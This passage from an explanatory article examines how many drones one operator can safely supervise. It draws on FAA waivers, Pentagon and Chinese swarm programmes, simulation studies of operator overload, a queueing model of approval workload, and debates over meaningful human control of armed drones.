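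The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023) address this problem more directly. They ask applicants how the pilot will know that a drone has failed, respond if several fail at the same time, and stop all of them in an emergency. These are the right questions, but the section on multiple drones sets no limit on workload and does not require applicants to test how pilots handle several failures at once. An applicant could therefore answer with a written procedure that nobody can carry out under pressure.

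The security company's conditions changed within seven months. The January version of FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) also allowed six drones, but required the pilot to work in the same operations centre as an electronic observer, who can watch the system that detects other aircraft. The August version allows the pilot to work anywhere in the continental United States. The weight limit also rose, from 3.5 pounds to 10 pounds for drones with parachutes. A colleague in the same room might notice a stopped drone that the pilot has missed, so the August version may have removed a useful safeguard.

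### Plain-language orders and a claim of 96 drones

The Pentagon wants operators to command mixed fleets in ordinary language. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit and two partners announced a competition with up to $100 million in awards for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (DIU, 2026). This software would translate a commander's speech, text or touch input into instructions for the vehicles. Companies must complete each stage to enter the next, harder one.

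Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the partner organisations, wants people to direct the system by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also wants them to understand clearly at all times what it is doing and why.

These aims can conflict. A single order such as "inspect the harbour by noon and stay away from the ferry route" can cover fifty vehicles, but explaining what all fifty are doing takes much longer than explaining what five are doing. Miller argued that an operator who delegates to save mental work usually cannot know everything the automation does. The software would therefore have to select what to report, and a poor selection could leave the operator confident but mistaken about what the vehicles are doing.

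The announcement does not say how the organisers will measure understanding. They could stop an exercise and ask operators what each group of vehicles is about to do. In November, *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted a Pentagon statement that the project had "advanced". Results will follow after the programme ends.

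China's state broadcaster, CCTV, has claimed much more for a system called Atlas, saying that one person can control up to 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that all the information comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts, and that nobody has verified it independently. The figure is the reported capacity of one command vehicle, which can manage two launch vehicles with 48 drones each. The broadcast demonstration involved only three targets. Like the OFFSET figures, the claim means little without details of how many drones flew at once and what the person had to decide.

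According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of even tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because it is hard to build radio networks that let so many drones share data.

### Fifteen aircraft or three

Tests with experienced operators suggest that the number of drones one person can manage depends on which part of the job that person has to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of simulations with military operators. In the first study, five men with four to seven years of experience only monitored the condition of the aircraft, such as the engine and communications, and did not have to find anything with the cameras.

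The researchers improved the display step by step.

| Display | Aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for one aircraft at a time, with a paper checklist | 5 | Five minutes to check each aircraft |
| All aircraft at once, with each value marked normal, warning or fault | 5, then 10 | Two minutes to check each aircraft; most faults found in about five seconds |
| Values combined into four groups | 10 to 20 | Operators felt they were losing control after the 17th aircraft |
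| One status icon per aircraft on the map, with an alert for leaving the route | 10 to 20 | Operators managed 15 to 17 |
| Graphs of how each value had changed | 10 to 20 | Operators managed up to 10 |

Porat and colleagues conclude that one experienced operator can supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently. Graphs (last row) helped operators find the cause of a fault much faster, in less than five minutes in 95% of cases instead of 13 minutes on average. But operators with graphs spent more time looking for causes and could supervise fewer aircraft. The figure of 15 therefore applies to operators who notice faults but don't find out what caused them.

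The evidence is also thin because the same five people tested every display, at least a month apart, and may have improved with practice.

In the second study, ten operators had to manage missions and cameras as well. With two aircraft linked so that one followed the other, they kept a moving vehicle locked in view 42% of the time, compared with 31% with a single aircraft (p < .05). They then had three aircraft and three tasks: watching a building, following a vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Seven of the ten operators quit before the end, although each session lasted only four minutes and no two of its eight events were simultaneous.

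The limit of three aircraft comes from a third study, in which one operator had extra tools and an easier mission. One tool made a camera jump automatically through a list of points. With three aircraft, single operators missed 3% of the vehicles entering and leaving a building, while teams of three without the tools missed 1%, a significant difference (p < .01). However, the teams reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for single operators, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of 3.5.

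Operators working alone with four aircraft and four video feeds felt lost, and some stopped watching one of the feeds. Only five people took part in this test, and Porat and colleagues give no scores because the results were hard to analyse.

Four is also the usual limit for American police pilots. This does not show that the FAA is wrong, because a police pilot will rarely need to watch four video feeds closely at once, and Skydio's drones probably do more of the flying than the simulated aircraft did. But if four drones are filming four separate incidents, the pilot's job is much more like the one in which Porat's operators felt lost. The waivers would be easier to judge if they limited incidents per pilot as well as drones.

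### When several aircraft fail at once

*Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations* (McGuire and Monarrez, 2021) describes a US Naval Postgraduate School test of what happens when several aircraft need help at once. Six operators managed up to four simulated ScanEagles, small fixed-wing reconnaissance drones. In one scenario, they checked and launched four aircraft in turn while emergencies occurred at separate times. In another, all four had engine failures. In a third, two had engine failures and two climbed out of control. In the fourth, each aircraft had a critical or catastrophic emergency.

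Five of the six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one aircraft. Some left aircraft in uncleared airspace, and operators misdiagnosed some errors and missed others. There was also a collision problem. Operators said it was hard to deal with two or more errors at once and to avoid "tunnel vision", or focusing on one problem and losing track of the rest. Their pupils were wider when they managed additional aircraft, a sign of greater mental effort. McGuire and Monarrez conclude that ScanEagle operators are not yet prepared to control several aircraft.

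The conclusion is reasonable for these emergencies, but the sample is small. Five out of six is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and nearly 100%. In the scenario with two climbing aircraft, operators also had to choose between respecting airspace limits and saving an aircraft, so some of the violations may have been good decisions.

The emergencies were also deliberately extreme. Suppose each of four drones has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any hour. If failures are independent, two or more drones will fail in the same hour roughly once in 1,700 hours, which a regulator might accept. But failures often have a common cause, such as a storm, a faulty software update or a lost radio network, which can make several drones fail within a minute of each other. The OFFSET exercises had both high winds and repeated network failures on a single day.

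DroneXL writes that with Skydio's automatic responses, a pilot does not lose awareness of the other drones when one has an emergency. The ScanEagle operators lost track of other aircraft in this situation. Skydio's automation may well prevent that, for example by landing a failing drone without the pilot's help, but a similar test with police pilots is needed to establish whether it does.

### One area, many approvals

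An operator who marks an area only once may still have to decide on a separate request each time a drone finds something. Let *n* be the number of drones, *r* the number of requests each makes per hour, and *a* the time needed to check one. The operator's work per hour is then

approval time = *n* × *r* × *a*

In this invented example, each drone sends six requests an hour, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each one. A single drone takes up three minutes of every hour, and 20 drones take up the whole hour. Requests start to pile up before that, because they arrive at irregular times. If they arrive at random and *u* is the share of time the operator is busy, queueing theory gives

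average wait = *a* × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait for a request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 10 drones to 19 nearly doubles the work but makes the average wait 19 times as long. Drawing the search area might take two minutes for any of these teams.

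Requests to the operator do not always grow in proportion to the number of drones. If 20 drones search the same small district as 10, they find the same parked cars sooner. The operator may get no more requests in total than with 10 drones, as long as the software recognises when two drones have reported the same car. Requests do keep growing if a larger team covers more ground, or if each drone carries something that needs its own decision, such as a parcel.

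### Meaningful human control

Many people want armed or otherwise dangerous systems to remain under meaningful human control. According to Horowitz and Scharre, as cited by Steane and colleagues, this requires that people can make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information about the consequences, and are properly trained.

Individual approval seems the obvious way to meet this demand, because someone reviews each case shortly before the action, when the information is most recent, and can refuse. If something goes wrong, investigators can find out who approved the action and what that person saw. Regular decisions may also keep the operator engaged. Steane and colleagues warn that people who only supervise for long periods may lose track of what the system is doing.

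The Straits Times describes one Ukrainian system in which drones wait for the operator to identify the targets, while another Ukrainian company is working towards drones that complete a whole mission with minimal human supervision.

The case against individual approval is that it can become a formality. With 100 drones, the operator in the example would get 600 requests an hour, which leaves six seconds for each. The operator would still approve every action, but would hardly be making informed decisions. Time pressure would probably also worsen the over-reliance on automation that Dzindolet and colleagues found. An operator who spends an hour studying a map before marking an area may understand that decision better than any of the 600 approvals.

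Some definitions of meaningful control do not require separate approvals. Steane and colleagues cite two conditions from Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to morally relevant facts and adjust its behaviour to what its operators or designers intended. Tracing requires that someone can trace the outcome back to a person involved in the system's design or operation. A system could meet both conditions even if its operator only marked an area and set limits.

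In practice, both conditions are hard to meet this way. An operator who marks an empty area at noon has not decided what should happen if people walk into it at one o'clock. To meet the tracking condition, the software would have to recognise them and respond as the operator would have wanted, a judgement that individual approval leaves to a person. Tracing is also weaker, because investigators could trace a mistake to the operator who drew the area and the designer who set the threshold for recognising people, but neither of them decided on the case that went wrong.

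How much a single command should cover therefore depends on what can change before the drones act and whether anyone can undo a mistake. A drone that takes a poor route can turn round, so operators have little reason to approve each route. A delivery is harder to correct once the parcel has landed, and the Ukrainian operators steer the drone by hand for that part. Individual approval is slow, but if a mistake could kill someone, that is a reason to give each operator fewer drones rather than to drop the approval.

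In the example, checking requests from 100 drones would take at least five people working without a pause. Ten people with ten drones each would be busy half of the time, and requests would wait 15 seconds on average. One person could still send out all 100 drones with a single command, but approving what the drones do would take ten people.
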